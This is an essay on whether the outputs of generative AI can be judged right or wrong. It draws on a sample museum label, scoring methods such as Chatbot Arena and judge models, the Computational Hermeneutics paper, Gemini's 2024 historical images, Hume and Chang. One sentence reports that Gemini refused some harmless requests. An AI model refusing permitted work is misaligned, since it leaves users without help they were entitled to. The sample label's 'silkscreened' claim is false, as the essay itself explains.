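# Whether the outputs of generative AI can be judged right or wrong, or only relative to interpretive assumptions

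## What is being judged in a generated text or image

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. The best-known examples are chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue a passage word by word. A request for the square root of 64 has one correct answer, 8. But many different outputs could equally well satisfy an open-ended request, such as one for a metaphor about time or a picture of a harbor at dawn.

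Companies rank their models by how well they handle requests for text and images, and users decide whether to keep the results. It is less clear what kind of judgment they are making. *Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) argues that calling a model's essay or image right or wrong is like asking whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*. A reader can answer, but the answer depends on the reader's assumptions. The paper's comparison concerns whole outputs. A judge can also assess parts of an output separately, and some parts look much easier to judge than others.

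Open-ended requests probably make up a large share of ordinary use. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to sort 37,426 queries from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, by whether each allows one valid answer or several. After filtering, about three in four queries were open-ended (26,070, compared with 8,817 closed-ended).

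The count covers only English queries of 15 to 200 characters sent to GPT-4, so it leaves out other languages and any request long enough to carry detailed instructions. The sorting also took judgment. The closed-ended group includes a request for an email thanking Kathy for her reply and telling her that her invoice had arrived, although many different emails would do. Jiang and colleagues showed 100 of the open-ended queries to three people each, and the majority agreed with the sorting for 89 of them, but this check did not cover the closed-ended queries. When the same people estimated how many reasonable answers a query allowed, they chose "fewer than 3" 19% of the time and "more than 20" 35% of the time. Open-endedness is therefore a matter of degree, and three in four is a rough figure for this sort of query.

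### A label for thirty-two soup cans

Suppose someone asks a model for a 150-word museum label for Andy Warhol's *Campbell's Soup Cans*, and the model returns this:

> Andy Warhol's Campbell's Soup Cans (1962) consists of thirty-two canvases, each twenty inches high and sixteen wide, one for every variety of soup the company then sold. Warhol silkscreened the cans onto the canvas, and at first glance only the flavor names differ. The work criticizes consumer culture. By putting a cheap tin where a portrait or landscape once hung, Warhol shows how advertising has made tastes so uniform that one choice looks much like another. The repetition stands for the supermarket shelf and the sameness of the lives supplied from it. When the paintings were first shown, in Los Angeles that same year, they stood on a ledge, like goods in a store. More than sixty years later, the work is still powerful and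 as relevant as ever.

Several of these statements can be checked against published sources. The Museum of Modern Art in New York (MoMA) owns the work, and its page on the paintings, *Andy Warhol. Campbell's Soup Cans*, gives the year as 1962, the number of canvases as 32 and the size of each as 20 by 16 inches. The page also confirms that Campbell's then sold 32 varieties. Reder (2015), in *Serial & Singular*, a post on the museum's website, places the first exhibition at the Ferus Gallery in Los Angeles in 1962, with a ledge under the canvases. The label is true on these points, whatever the reader thinks of Warhol.

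The word "silkscreened" is almost certainly false. According to MoMA, Warhol outlined each can in pencil, painted it by hand using a projector for the lettering, and stamped the fleur-de-lys pattern along the bottom. Reder adds that Warhol discovered silkscreen soon after finishing these canvases. However, in a recording on MoMA's *1950–1980* page, the curator Ann Temkin includes silk screening in a list of the processes he used for the work. The two detailed accounts of how he made it outweigh a passing mention in a list, and if doubt remained, a conservator could examine the paint to determine whether he used a screen.

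The sentence "The work criticizes consumer culture" is different because nothing in the catalog record confirms or refutes it. In its own texts, the museum favors other readings, including that the work challenges the idea that a painting must be original. The next two sentences in the label support the claim by saying what the cheap tin and the repetition mean, but a skeptic would question those interpretations too.

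### Description, interpretation, evaluation

Philosophers of art distinguish description, interpretation and evaluation. A description is a statement of what a text or image plainly contains, and people can check it without a theory of what the work means. An interpretation is a claim about what the work means or what some part of it does in the whole. An evaluation is a judgment of how good the work is, overall or in some respect.

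In *Artistic interpretation* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), Alan Goldman distinguishes descriptions from interpretations by how people arrive at them, not by how certain they are. People describe what they directly perceive, and audiences who know the medium agree about it. They infer interpretations to explain what they have described. A viewer who says that thirty-two canvases show nearly the same can is describing them, and one who adds that the sameness stands for the lives of shoppers is proposing an explanation. Some interpretations are still certain. Readers of *Macbeth* know that Lady Macbeth is ambitious, although this is an interpretation of her character.

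Description also limits interpretation, since an acceptable reading has to account for what is in the work. The brushwork in Warhol's soup cans, for example, counts against reading them as proof that he had handed his painting over to a machine. Some theorists deny that description and interpretation can be separated, because what counts as a fact in a work may depend on how one reads it. *The Turn of the Screw* has ghosts in it only if it is a ghost story. Goldman replies that even in such disputes, nobody doubts what the words or painted shapes are. This reply seems right for the soup cans, since people can count the canvases without agreeing about anything else.

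Often a single sentence contains both fact and interpretation. The label reports that the paintings stood on a ledge, "like goods in a store". The ledge is a fact, while the comparison, which also appears in the museum's own gallery label, is the beginning of an interpretation. Irving Blum, who ran the gallery, added the ledge because he had trouble getting the pictures to look level. He later said of it, "Cans sit on shelves. Why not?" Warhol didn't choose the ledge and never got to Los Angeles to see the show. The arrangement is therefore decent evidence of how the first visitors saw the work, but much weaker evidence of what Warhol meant.

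Judging the label is also different from judging the paintings it is about. "This label has 150 words and calls the work a criticism of consumer culture" describes the output, and it is accurate whatever Warhol's paintings mean. An examiner who wants to know only whether the model followed its instructions needs no opinion about Pop art. "This label treats Warhol as a satirist" interprets the output, and "this label is flat" evaluates it. The same distinctions apply to images. If the model had made a poster for the exhibition, anyone could count the cans on it and check the spelling, but people might disagree about whether the poster mocks the soup and, separately, about whether it is a good poster.

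### Truth, quality and fitness for a purpose

The label's last sentence is its weakest. It contains hardly anything that could be false, since "very powerful" and "as relevant today as ever" would fit almost any famous work of art. Using both "still" and "remains" is also redundant. Most editors would probably cut the sentence, though no museum record could confirm that prediction. Replacing "silkscreened" with "painted" would make the label more accurate, but the last sentence would still be dull.

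Critics of AI writing often complain both that it is wrong and that it is badly written. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, argue that people judge generated text and images with habits they learned from art, including from museum placards. They discuss Douglas Hofstadter's response to a chatbot's mock first-person account of why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He objected that it got his reasons wrong, which he was in a position to know. He also found the sentences vague and vapid, which is a separate objection because an account that gave the right reasons could have been just as vapid.

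Fitness for a purpose is a separate thing to judge. Besides its gallery label of about 100 words, MoMA prints a label for children, which opens with a pun on "super" and explains that Warhol ate the soup for lunch almost daily for twenty years. Both texts are competent, but if they were swapped, neither would suit its readers. Another version, the recording *Materials & Process*, covers much the same material and then adds a question for listeners about what they consume every day.

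Once someone states the purpose of an output, parts of the verdict become easy to check. If a user asks for a 150-word label, anyone can confirm the length by counting the words. But if the user didn't specify the readers, a judge who calls the label too difficult or too simple has assumed an audience. This is an interpretive assumption, something a judge takes for granted about purpose, context, genre or values in order to reach a verdict. The judge may have good grounds for it, but another judge could make a different assumption and reach the opposite verdict without misreading the text.

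### Three ways of scoring

Developers and researchers mostly score outputs in one of three ways, and each picks up different things in a text like the label.

One way to judge an output is to compare it with a reference answer, also called ground truth, which has been fixed in advance as correct. For a multiple-choice question, this means checking whether the two match. For longer texts, programs measure how closely the output resembles something a person wrote. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) surveys these measures. BLEU, developed for machine translation in 2002, counts the runs of words that the output shares with the reference and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. BERTScore, from 2020, converts words into lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings, then compares the lists.

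If the museum's gallery label is the reference, BLEU would give a low score to an accurate label in different words, a failing that Oliva and colleagues describe for word-matching measures in general. Measures of meaning handle paraphrase better, but they can rate a sentence and its negation as similar. A copy of the museum's text with "hand-painted" changed to "silkscreened" would probably score well on both kinds of measure. A more basic difficulty is that the museum's label is just one good label, and nobody has established it as the correct one.

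Another way is to ask people which of two outputs they prefer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a public website where a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". They chose comparison because it is hard to hold a crowd of strangers to one grading standard. A statistical model named after Bradley and Terry then turns the votes into scores. If two models have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a voter prefers the one with score *a* is

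1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing, and no score by itself shows that an answer is good. On 22 November 2026, the site, now called Arena (2026), ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for creative writing with 1,525 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,521. If the displayed points follow the convention of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, voters would prefer a model with a four-point lead about 50.6% of the time.

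Voters say whether an answer is good enough only when they press the "both are bad" button, and their standard for pressing it changes over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1,260,967 votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change during that period. It assumes that a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below a threshold. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and, for the same pair of models, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among returning voters, so newcomers with stricter tastes cannot fully explain the increase. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. The same reader might therefore have accepted an answer in 2023 and rejected an identical one a year later.

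The remaining method uses a judge model, a language model that scores the outputs of other models. It may grade one text or choose between two. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) recounts findings, including some by *Chatbot Arena*'s developers, that a judge model can favor an answer for its position on the page or its length. A judge model can work without a reference text, which is much of its appeal for stories and essays, but it may do far better with one. In an experiment in *RAVEL* (2026), a judge model's preferences on one writing task matched those of human raters 92% of the time with a reference text and 56% without one, not far above the result of guessing between two texts.

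How closely a judge model agrees with people also depends on what it is judging. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that a judge model agreed with people 89.9% of the time on features that included whether a story followed its prompt, whether it was complete and what genre it belonged to. People agreed with one another 91.6% of the time. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much poorer result for a judge model that scored human-written stories on eleven subjective dimensions, including surprise. On ten of the eleven, its rank correlation with human scores did not exceed 0.30, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The two studies used different measures on different stories, so their figures can't be compared directly. But the gap is in the direction one would expect, because whether a story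 is complete is close to a matter of description, unlike whether it is surprising.

Averages can hide disagreement about individual outputs. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, finds that judge models rank whole story-writing systems much as people do, but that their scores for single stories track human scores only weakly or moderately. A museum deciding whether to approve one label needs a score for that label. Yet any single score would combine the silkscreen error, the reading of Warhol and the weak last sentence, which call for different kinds of verdict. The question is therefore which parts of an output have a verdict that holds for every judge.

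## The case that verdicts depend on interpretive assumptions

*Computational Hermeneutics*, the source of the comparison with *Anna Karenina*, gives a general reason to doubt that a verdict on a whole essay or image could hold for every judge. Cody Kommers, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, and 37 co-authors, including literary scholars and computer scientists, published it in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in February 2026.

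They object to the way developers usually test models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and using one means assuming that good answers to a task converge. They accept this assumption for tasks where success has a single definition, but reject it for writing a letter, painting a portrait, cooking a meal or talking with a friend. Giving a letter of condolence seven out of ten would leave out most of what the letter was for. They argue that a judge has to choose between possibly conflicting interpretations of what the letter means in its setting, and that measuring how far it differs from a standard letter does not settle the choice.

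The paper compares judging a model's output right or wrong to asking whether *Anna Karenina* is better than *Jane Eyre*, whether Laozi's *Tao Te Ching* prescribes the right spiritual life, and whether Warhol's soup cans criticized American consumerism or celebrated it. In all three cases, it holds that judgments are possible but "depend crucially on the underlying assumptions" of whoever interprets. How closely a chatbot's answer resembles a novel, a scripture or a painting is a separate question. The claim applies directly to one sentence in the museum label, "The work criticizes consumer culture". A judge who takes repetition in art to be ironic will probably accept that sentence, while one who starts from Warhol's habit of eating the soup for lunch may well object.

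The theory behind this case comes from hermeneutics, which began with the study of the Bible and examines interpretation and what makes one interpretation better than another. Its central idea is the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader understands each part of a work through the whole and the whole through its parts. Suppose a poem opens with a closed door. A reader takes the door for a sign of grief, then learns that the poem is about a child playing hide-and-seek and reinterprets the door. The reader needed some guess about the whole poem to interpret the door at all, so there was no neutral place to start, but the rest of the poem corrected that guess. The circle therefore explains why interpreters always bring assumptions, but it gives no reason to think that the text will support every assumption.

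### Situatedness, plurality and ambiguity

Kommers and colleagues describe three challenges that they think any generative system faces. One is situatedness, meaning that an interpretation always comes from some point of view, even when nobody mentions it. A present-day reader of *Huckleberry Finn* has a different relation to the book from an American who read it when it was new, although the words are the same. This is easy to forget with chatbots, because their answers seem to come from a mind that has read everything and has no particular point of view. Kommers and colleagues want the perspective identified as a perspective. The museum label fails this standard whether or not its reading of Warhol is sound, because it states as fact that the work criticizes consumer culture, without indicating who reads it that way.

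Plurality is the challenge that different communities interpret things through different frameworks, so what one group calls a bias another may value. The paper's example is "slop", a dismissive word for mass-produced AI content. Material that deserves the name in one setting may have meaning or aesthetic appeal for people in another. The paper concludes that evaluators should ask how appropriate an output is within a cultural framework instead of how accurate it is.

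This part of the case is weaker than the rest. The authors note that many people in the humanities believe several valid interpretations can coexist, but the popularity of a view is not an argument for it, and disagreement between two communities does not by itself show that both are right. The authors also extend this plurality from matters of taste to matters of fact when they say that one tradition may dismiss as unsubstantiated what another treats as authoritative. People do trust different authorities, but a tradition that dated the soup cans to 1950 would have the date wrong.

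The remaining challenge, ambiguity, arises even for a single reader with a single text. The argument here relies on Hans-Georg Gadamer, the German philosopher whose *Truth and Method* (1960) shaped modern hermeneutics. Gadamer used the word "horizon" for what a person can see from a particular place in history. He described understanding as a fusion of horizons, in which the reader's outlook meets that of the work and changes as a result. On this view, the meaning is not already in the text before someone reads it.

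The authors also argue that nobody could compute a definitive interpretation of a work, because many features of a reader's background might bear on many features of the work, and there are too many possible combinations. With only 20 features on each side, there are 400 possible pairings and 2^400 ways of choosing which of them matter. A feminist or post-colonial reading makes the task manageable by deciding in advance which features to consider.

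The arithmetic is right, but it proves less than it seems to. Nobody can search every possible game of chess either, and a chess position can still have a best move. A reader can also reject enormous numbers of combinations at once. For example, the visible brushwork on the soup cans is reason to reject every combination that assumes a machine painted them. The paper's stronger argument is that ambiguity is sometimes an asset. A program that translates "light" has to decide whether it means illumination or low weight, but a poet may want both meanings, and settling every such choice would make the poem worse.

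Gadamer's work only partly supports this case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer*, he rejected both subjectivism and relativism. He defended prejudice in the old sense of a judgment made beforehand, which opens a subject up to the reader and which the reader can revise, such as the expectation that a text will turn out to be a coherent whole. Kommers and colleagues take his account of interpretation as play to mean a creative, open-ended weighing of different meanings. In the encyclopedia's account, however, play has an order of its own, and players give themselves over to it. That leaves room for many readings, but the work helps determine which ones succeed.

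### Do the models interpret too?

Kommers and colleagues also claim that generative systems themselves interpret, not only the people who judge their outputs. They call these systems "context machines" because they repeatedly predict what comes next from everything so far. In a language model, the next item is a token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, learned from which words appear near each other in a huge collection of text.

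The authors' main evidence is self-attention, the mechanism by which these models relate tokens to one another. For each token *i*, the model works out a weight *w* for every token *j* that it can draw on, and then adds up their information in those proportions:

new value of *i* = Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼ* *vⱼ*

Here *vⱼ* is the information that token *j* supplies, and the weights for each token add up to one. Many layers of the model repeat the step. In "the suitcase was light", the token "light" can draw heavily on "suitcase", which moves its numbers toward the meaning related to weight and away from the one related to lamps. The paper calls this "the hermeneutic circle in action", since the model keeps using the sequence to revise each part and the parts to revise the sequence.

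The comparison is suggestive but loose. In most chatbots, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so "light" draws on "suitcase" but not the reverse. The reader of the poem, by contrast, went back and reinterpreted the door, and also found that their view of the whole poem was mistaken. No single step in the formula corresponds to that discovery, although a model may learn to do something like it across many layers, or by commenting on its own earlier words.

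*Computational Hermeneutics* puts "do" in quotation marks when it says that models do interpretation, and it warns that the process differs from human interpretation. Razeghi (2026), in *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, uses the same hermeneutic tradition but grants models less, reserving understanding for people, who live in a history and can answer for what they say. A model's output is then a candidate reading for someone to test. Razeghi also reports an argument by Pinell, based on Gadamer, that language models have not acquired natural language at all, because they lack a world, genuine understanding, a community to talk with and a tradition. Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) write in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* that "Models make words, but people make meaning". Maria Antoniak and Meredith Martin co-wrote both this paper and *Computational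 Hermeneutics*. Given the quotation marks around "do", the two papers' positions may be compatible, but they certainly lean toward different answers on whether models interpret.

One can accept that verdicts on outputs depend on assumptions without accepting that models interpret. Razeghi, for example, denies that models understand anything but still holds that a generated reading of a law or a scripture needs a declared frame, supporting passages and defensible alternatives.

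The inference also fails in the other direction. A model that answers "8" when asked for the square root of 64 uses the same embeddings and self-attention as one that writes a museum label, and "8" is right. Kommers and colleagues say that several next tokens can be legitimate and that models preserve that uncertainty by choosing among them probabilistically. But a model may also give a small probability to "7", and that does not make 7 a legitimate interpretation of the question. The claim about context machines describes how the systems work and is separate from the claim that verdicts depend on interpretive assumptions.

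Interpretive assumptions help explain some disagreements. When a request for a label doesn't say who will read the label, the model's text and the judge's verdict each depend on an assumed audience, and the two audiences may differ. This is true whether we call what the model did interpretation or calculation.

### How strong is the claim?

The weakest version of the claim that verdicts depend on assumptions is that many different outputs can be acceptable. This is hardly controversial, and outputs can still be right or wrong if it is true. If a model is asked for a prime number below 20, there are eight correct answers, but 15 is wrong whoever is judging. Kommers and colleagues hold that cultural tasks have many acceptable outcomes, but they also make a stronger claim.

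They also say that an interpretation always takes a point of view and that there is no legitimate "view from nowhere", meaning that no verdict is free of assumptions. Taken without limit, this claim covers arithmetic too. People say the square root of 64 is 8 because they follow a convention that "the square root" means the positive one, although minus 8 multiplied by itself also makes 64. Nobody argues about the answer because everybody who does arithmetic shares the convention. Verdicts on sums and essays therefore both depend on assumptions, but people who judge essays often start from different assumptions and have no agreed convention to fall back on. How far people share assumptions is a matter of degree and can vary from one sentence of an output to the next.

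A verdict that depends on interpretive assumptions could still be correct given a purpose and an audience. Kommers and colleagues do not make the much stronger claim that no verdict is ever correct, and it does not follow from the others. They write that judgments are possible, call some interpretations valid or legitimate, and ask how anyone can know that an interpretation is a good one. They also say that AI systems could interpret better than they do now, which would make no sense if no interpretation were better than another. Their most radical sentences deny that meaning is a fixed property of a text and that closeness to a ground truth can measure success in a cultural task. Those sentences rule out only one source of correctness and one method of scoring.

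The paper is weaker on how to tell a good assumption from a bad one. The authors say that hermeneutics can help state what makes an interpretation legitimate, but they do not state it themselves. Their practical advice is about designing benchmarks. The paper gives a curator no test for deciding whether "Warhol despised soup" is another legitimate reading.

Three earlier works by overlapping groups of authors show how the idea developed, and all three take it about equally far. *Provocations from the Humanities*, which first circulated in 2025, draws on Roland Barthes, the French critic who argued that a text's meaning lies in the reader's interpretation rather than the author's intention. Klein and colleagues immediately add that, "far from enabling a descent into relativism", such theories widen the idea of meaning and direct attention to the communities that create it.

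In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) explain the role of context using the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between thin description, which records behavior or reduces it to numbers, and thick description, which explains what the behavior means to the people involved. Their classic example is the Kula ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous waters in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A record of the trades would make no sense to someone who did not know that the objects stood for achievement and social standing.

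*Meaning Is Not A Metric* uses the thumbs-up, which means approval in Western cultures but can be an insult in parts of the Middle East and Africa, to show that a symbol has no single meaning. The example also shows that a meaning can be definite once the context is known. A guidebook that recommended the gesture as a friendly greeting where people take it as an insult would be giving bad advice, and its author could not defend it by citing customs elsewhere. The paper is cautious about right and wrong. It says that the point of recording meaning is not to find right and wrong answers, and that there are "no *easy* answers".

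The argument about benchmarks comes from *Doing AI Differently*, a white paper by Hemment, Kommers and colleagues that the Alan Turing Institute published in July 2025. They describe a "qualitative turn", in which AI moved from producing mostly numbers to producing text and images that belong to human culture, and argue that benchmarking breaks down in areas "without clear ground truth". They also made the complaint about an all-knowing chatbot that speaks from no particular point of view, which the 2026 paper repeats in almost the same words.

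The white paper *Doing AI Differently* says that AI systems produce cultural content but "lack frameworks for interpreting" it, and proposes research to build systems that could. The account given seven months later describes the systems as already interpreting and only needing to do it better. The view of outputs stayed much the same, which is another sign that the claim about outputs is separable from the claim about the machines.

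### Gemini's historical pictures

Historical images from Google's chatbot Gemini make a good test case because Google itself called them wrong. In February 2024, Gemini was producing racially diverse pictures of Nazi-era soldiers, Vikings and the Founding Fathers of the United States, according to Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race*. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), a study of diversity in image generators, also lists female popes. Google suspended the image feature on February 22 after a public outcry.

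The next day, Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But he wrote that a request for people in "particular cultural or historical contexts" should get an accurate response, and that the tuning had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. He called the results "embarrassing and wrong".

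Much of this supports Kommers and colleagues. Google applied one policy to every request, and the resulting variety improved the pictures of dog walkers but spoiled the pictures of soldiers. Nobody could tell this from the images alone, without knowing or assuming what the person wanted the picture for. In Kommers and colleagues' terms, the tuning ignored situatedness. Yet Raghavan used the word "wrong" without adding "from a historical point of view", and the addition seems unlikely to have improved his statement.

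For some requests, the verdict becomes plain once everyone reads the request as historical. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) defines "demographic factuality" as faithfulness to the real distribution of race or gender among the people in a historical event. Researchers used software to find the faces in generated images and classify them by race and gender, then compared the results with the historical record. On average, two methods that push models toward diversity lowered factual accuracy by 11.03% and raised the divergence from the real level of diversity by 181.66%. The experiment shows that researchers can score images against evidence after someone fixes the historical reading, although software that sorts faces by race makes mistakes and its categories are open to question.

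Broader requests are harder to judge. *Synthetic History* (2025), a test of how image generators depict the past, aimed to check the gender and race of people shown doing general activities across wide periods. It concluded that it could not establish a reliable factual baseline across so many cultures, regions and periods, so it used a language model's estimates as a rough substitute. Even a judge who cares only about accuracy might therefore be unable to give a firm verdict on a picture of people dancing in the eighteenth century. That judge lacks evidence, which is a different problem from having the wrong assumptions. More records would help in judging the dancers, but no number of records would settle whether a request for "a dancer" was about the eighteenth century.

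Google's "clearly" can be disputed. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, argue that there may not always be a clear line between requests where the images should show a range of people and requests where they should not. Their example is *Hamilton*, the acclaimed Broadway musical in which people of color play the Founding Fathers. They also argue that power and institutions have shaped the historical record, so an appeal to accuracy is less neutral than it looks.

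The point about the record is strong where historians overlooked people who were there. It does little to defend Gemini's pictures of German soldiers, since no plausible correction to the record would make them typical of the German army. *Hamilton* supports a narrower point than the one it is cited for. Its audience knows that the casting isn't meant to show what George Washington looked like. A picture of a Black Washington is right for someone who wants a poster for such a show and a mistake for someone who wants a portrait for a history textbook. The two verdicts don't contradict each other, because the requests are different.

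Shaw and colleagues also asked 29 people to build collages of ten images with four versions of an image generator. One version silently rewrote requests to make the people in the images more diverse, as Gemini reportedly had. Before drawing anything, another version offered several interpretations of the request, each with a justification taken from Wikipedia. Participants tended to reject images from the silent version as unfactual or inauthentic. They gave diversity as a reason for adding an image 28% of the time with that version and 48% of the time with the one that offered interpretations. This was a small laboratory study, it measured reflection rather than accuracy, and the two versions drew different pictures. Still, it suggests that people objected less to diversity itself than to software choosing an interpretation without telling them.

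The choice of interpretation can itself be criticized. When someone asks for "a 1943 German soldier", the year is good evidence that they want a soldier who looks as if he belongs in 1943. A judge who reads the request as historical is making an assumption, but a better one than the alternatives. The Verge drew a similar contrast in a report reproduced on downes.ca: all-white results would make historical sense for that request, but much less sense for "an American woman", where the difficulty is how to represent a diverse group in a few invented portraits.

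The verdict is less certain for the prompt "a pope." It gives no date, and the person might want an illustration for a lesson on the Vatican or for a novel set in 2090. A picture of a woman in papal robes would mislead the pupils but might suit the novel. Gemini could have responded with a question about the picture's intended use.

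## How far the comparison with novels, philosophy and pictures holds

We can often settle whether a picture of a pope is good by asking what it is for. We can't settle whether *Anna Karenina* is better than *Jane Eyre* that way, because neither Tolstoy nor Brontë was answering a reader's request. Kommers and colleagues raise the question about the novels alongside two others, about the way of life taught in the *Tao Te Ching* and about Warhol's soup cans.

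The three questions are less alike than the comparison suggests. Which of two novels is better is a question of evaluation, whether a way of life is right is a question of ethics, and whether the soup cans criticize consumerism is a question of interpretation. Each kind of question has its own kind of evidence, and a person could think that one of them has a true answer while doubting that the others do. Generated outputs can raise all three, since a user may wonder which of two drafts is better, whether a chatbot's advice is sound, or what a story means.

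### Ranking two great novels

*Of the Standard of Taste*, a 1757 essay by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, is the classic treatment of literary ranking. It starts from the skeptical argument that feelings, unlike beliefs, can't be false because they don't refer to anything outside themselves. On this view, if one reader loves a poem and another is bored by it, both feelings are real and neither misdescribes the poem, which is why people say there is no disputing about tastes.

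Hume accepts part of this, agreeing that beauty is not a quality in objects. But he notices that people follow the proverb and treat tastes as equal only when the works are close in quality. John Ogilby was a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, and anyone who ranked him equal to Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought "a mole-hill to be as high as Teneriffe".

Hume thought it just as obvious that the essayist Joseph Addison was superior to John Bunyan, but *The Pilgrim's Progress* probably has far more readers today than Addison does. A verdict can therefore seem as plain as the height of a mountain and still reflect the taste of its period. This is a reason to be careful about which rankings we call obvious, but only a weak reason to think that none are, since Ogilby's reputation has not revived.

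Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how one person's taste can be better than another's. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen try the wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather. The other likes it too, but tastes iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

Hume uses "delicacy" for the kinsmen's ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. They would have had this ability even if nobody had emptied the cask, but convincing others would have been harder. He thinks general principles can convince doubters in criticism, as the key did in the story. A critic can point to a principle behind works that a doubter already admires and then show that it applies to the work in dispute.

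However, the key proves less than Hume needs, because it shows that there was iron and leather in the cask but not that they made the wine worse. Some drinkers enjoy a hint of leather. Similarly, a reader who senses that every paragraph of a generated story ends on the same rhythm can prove it by going through the paragraphs, but that would not show that the repetition is a fault in that story.

Besides delicacy, Hume's true judge needs practice, comparison, freedom from prejudice and good sense. He explains these four mostly by what goes wrong without them. Critics without practice are confused and hesitant, and even practiced ones should read an important work more than once, because a first reading is hurried. People who have compared few works admire trifles. Those without good sense can't follow how the parts of a work fit together or serve its purpose. The standard of taste is the joint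 verdict of judges who have all five qualities. Someone who skims two generated poems once and votes for the livelier one falls far short of what Hume requires of a judge.

Hume thinks that to be free from prejudice, a critic reading a speech from another age or nation has to take the point of view of its original audience and imagine having that audience's opinions and interests. This is close to what Kommers and colleagues call situatedness, although Hume uses it to defend a common standard. He also shows how hard this is to do when, in the same essay, he calls the Qur'an a "wild and absurd performance" and assumes that a "peasant or Indian" would greatly admire the coarsest painting.

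Appealing to good judges would also be circular if they were simply the people who like good books. Hume replies that whether someone is a good judge is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. This works for some of the marks of a good judge, because one can find out how widely a critic has read, or whether the critic is friends with the author, without knowing whether the critic's verdicts are right. It works less well for delicacy, because Hume's best test of delicacy is whether a person responds to works that many nations and ages have admired.

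Hume also counts lasting admiration as evidence that a work is good. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, when envy, fashion and friendship could no longer explain his appeal. Readers have admired *Anna Karenina* and *Jane Eyre* for well over a century. A text that a model wrote a minute ago has no such record, so its judges lack the evidence that Hume trusted most.

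Hume says even true judges can differ for two reasons. One is the manners and opinions of their time and country. The other is temperament, which changes with age, so a reader's favorite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Some readers forgive twenty faults for one magnificent passage, while others can't bear mistakes. Hume calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and says no standard can decide between them, though critics would be in error if they condemned every kind of writing except their favorite.

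*Anna Karenina* and *Jane Eyre* fit this description well. A reader who wants a portrait of a whole society may prefer Tolstoy, and one who wants a single intense voice may prefer Brontë. Two judges with all five marks could never agree on which is better. Hume would largely agree with Kommers and colleagues that the verdict on this pair depends on what the reader brings to the novels.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

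The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) argues in *The Possibility of Parity* that two things can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Her main example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Most philosophers assume that if two things can be compared, one is better or they are equal, but if Chang is right, the two novels need not be equally good.

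Her argument begins with a small improvement. Applied to the novels, it goes like this:

1. As a novel, *Jane Eyre* is neither better nor worse than *Anna Karenina*.
2. A version of *Jane Eyre* with one clumsy sentence repaired is slightly better than the original.
3. The repaired version is still not better than *Anna Karenina*.

If the two novels had been equally good, the repair would have made Jane better than Anna, which contradicts the third step, so they were not equally good. In symbols, if *u* measures quality, *u*(Anna) = *u*(Jane) and *u*(Jane repaired) > *u*(Jane) imply *u*(Jane repaired) > *u*(Anna).

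A skeptic can reply that one novel is slightly better and people can't tell which. Chang answers with a person who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would not taste better than the coffee either. This person is not missing any information, because the question is only how the drinks taste to them. Nobody has that kind of authority over the merits of a novel, so Chang adds the case of a hiring committee. After studying everything that two philosophers have written, its members conclude that neither shows more talent. She argues that their careful study is positive evidence for that conclusion, and that they are not merely unable to decide. This seems plausible, although a thorough committee can still miss a small difference.

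Another reply is that the two novels can't be compared at all. Chang asks us to imagine a long series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless sculptor she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. It is hard to believe that one slight improvement could make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart. If it can't, then every sculptor in the series is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo.

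This argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although a single grain is not a heap. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's argument works the same way, by exploiting the vagueness of the word "comparable". Chang replies that things are either comparable or not, with no degrees in between, but admits that this may not be decisive. If her critics are right, it may be indeterminate which of the two artists is more creative.

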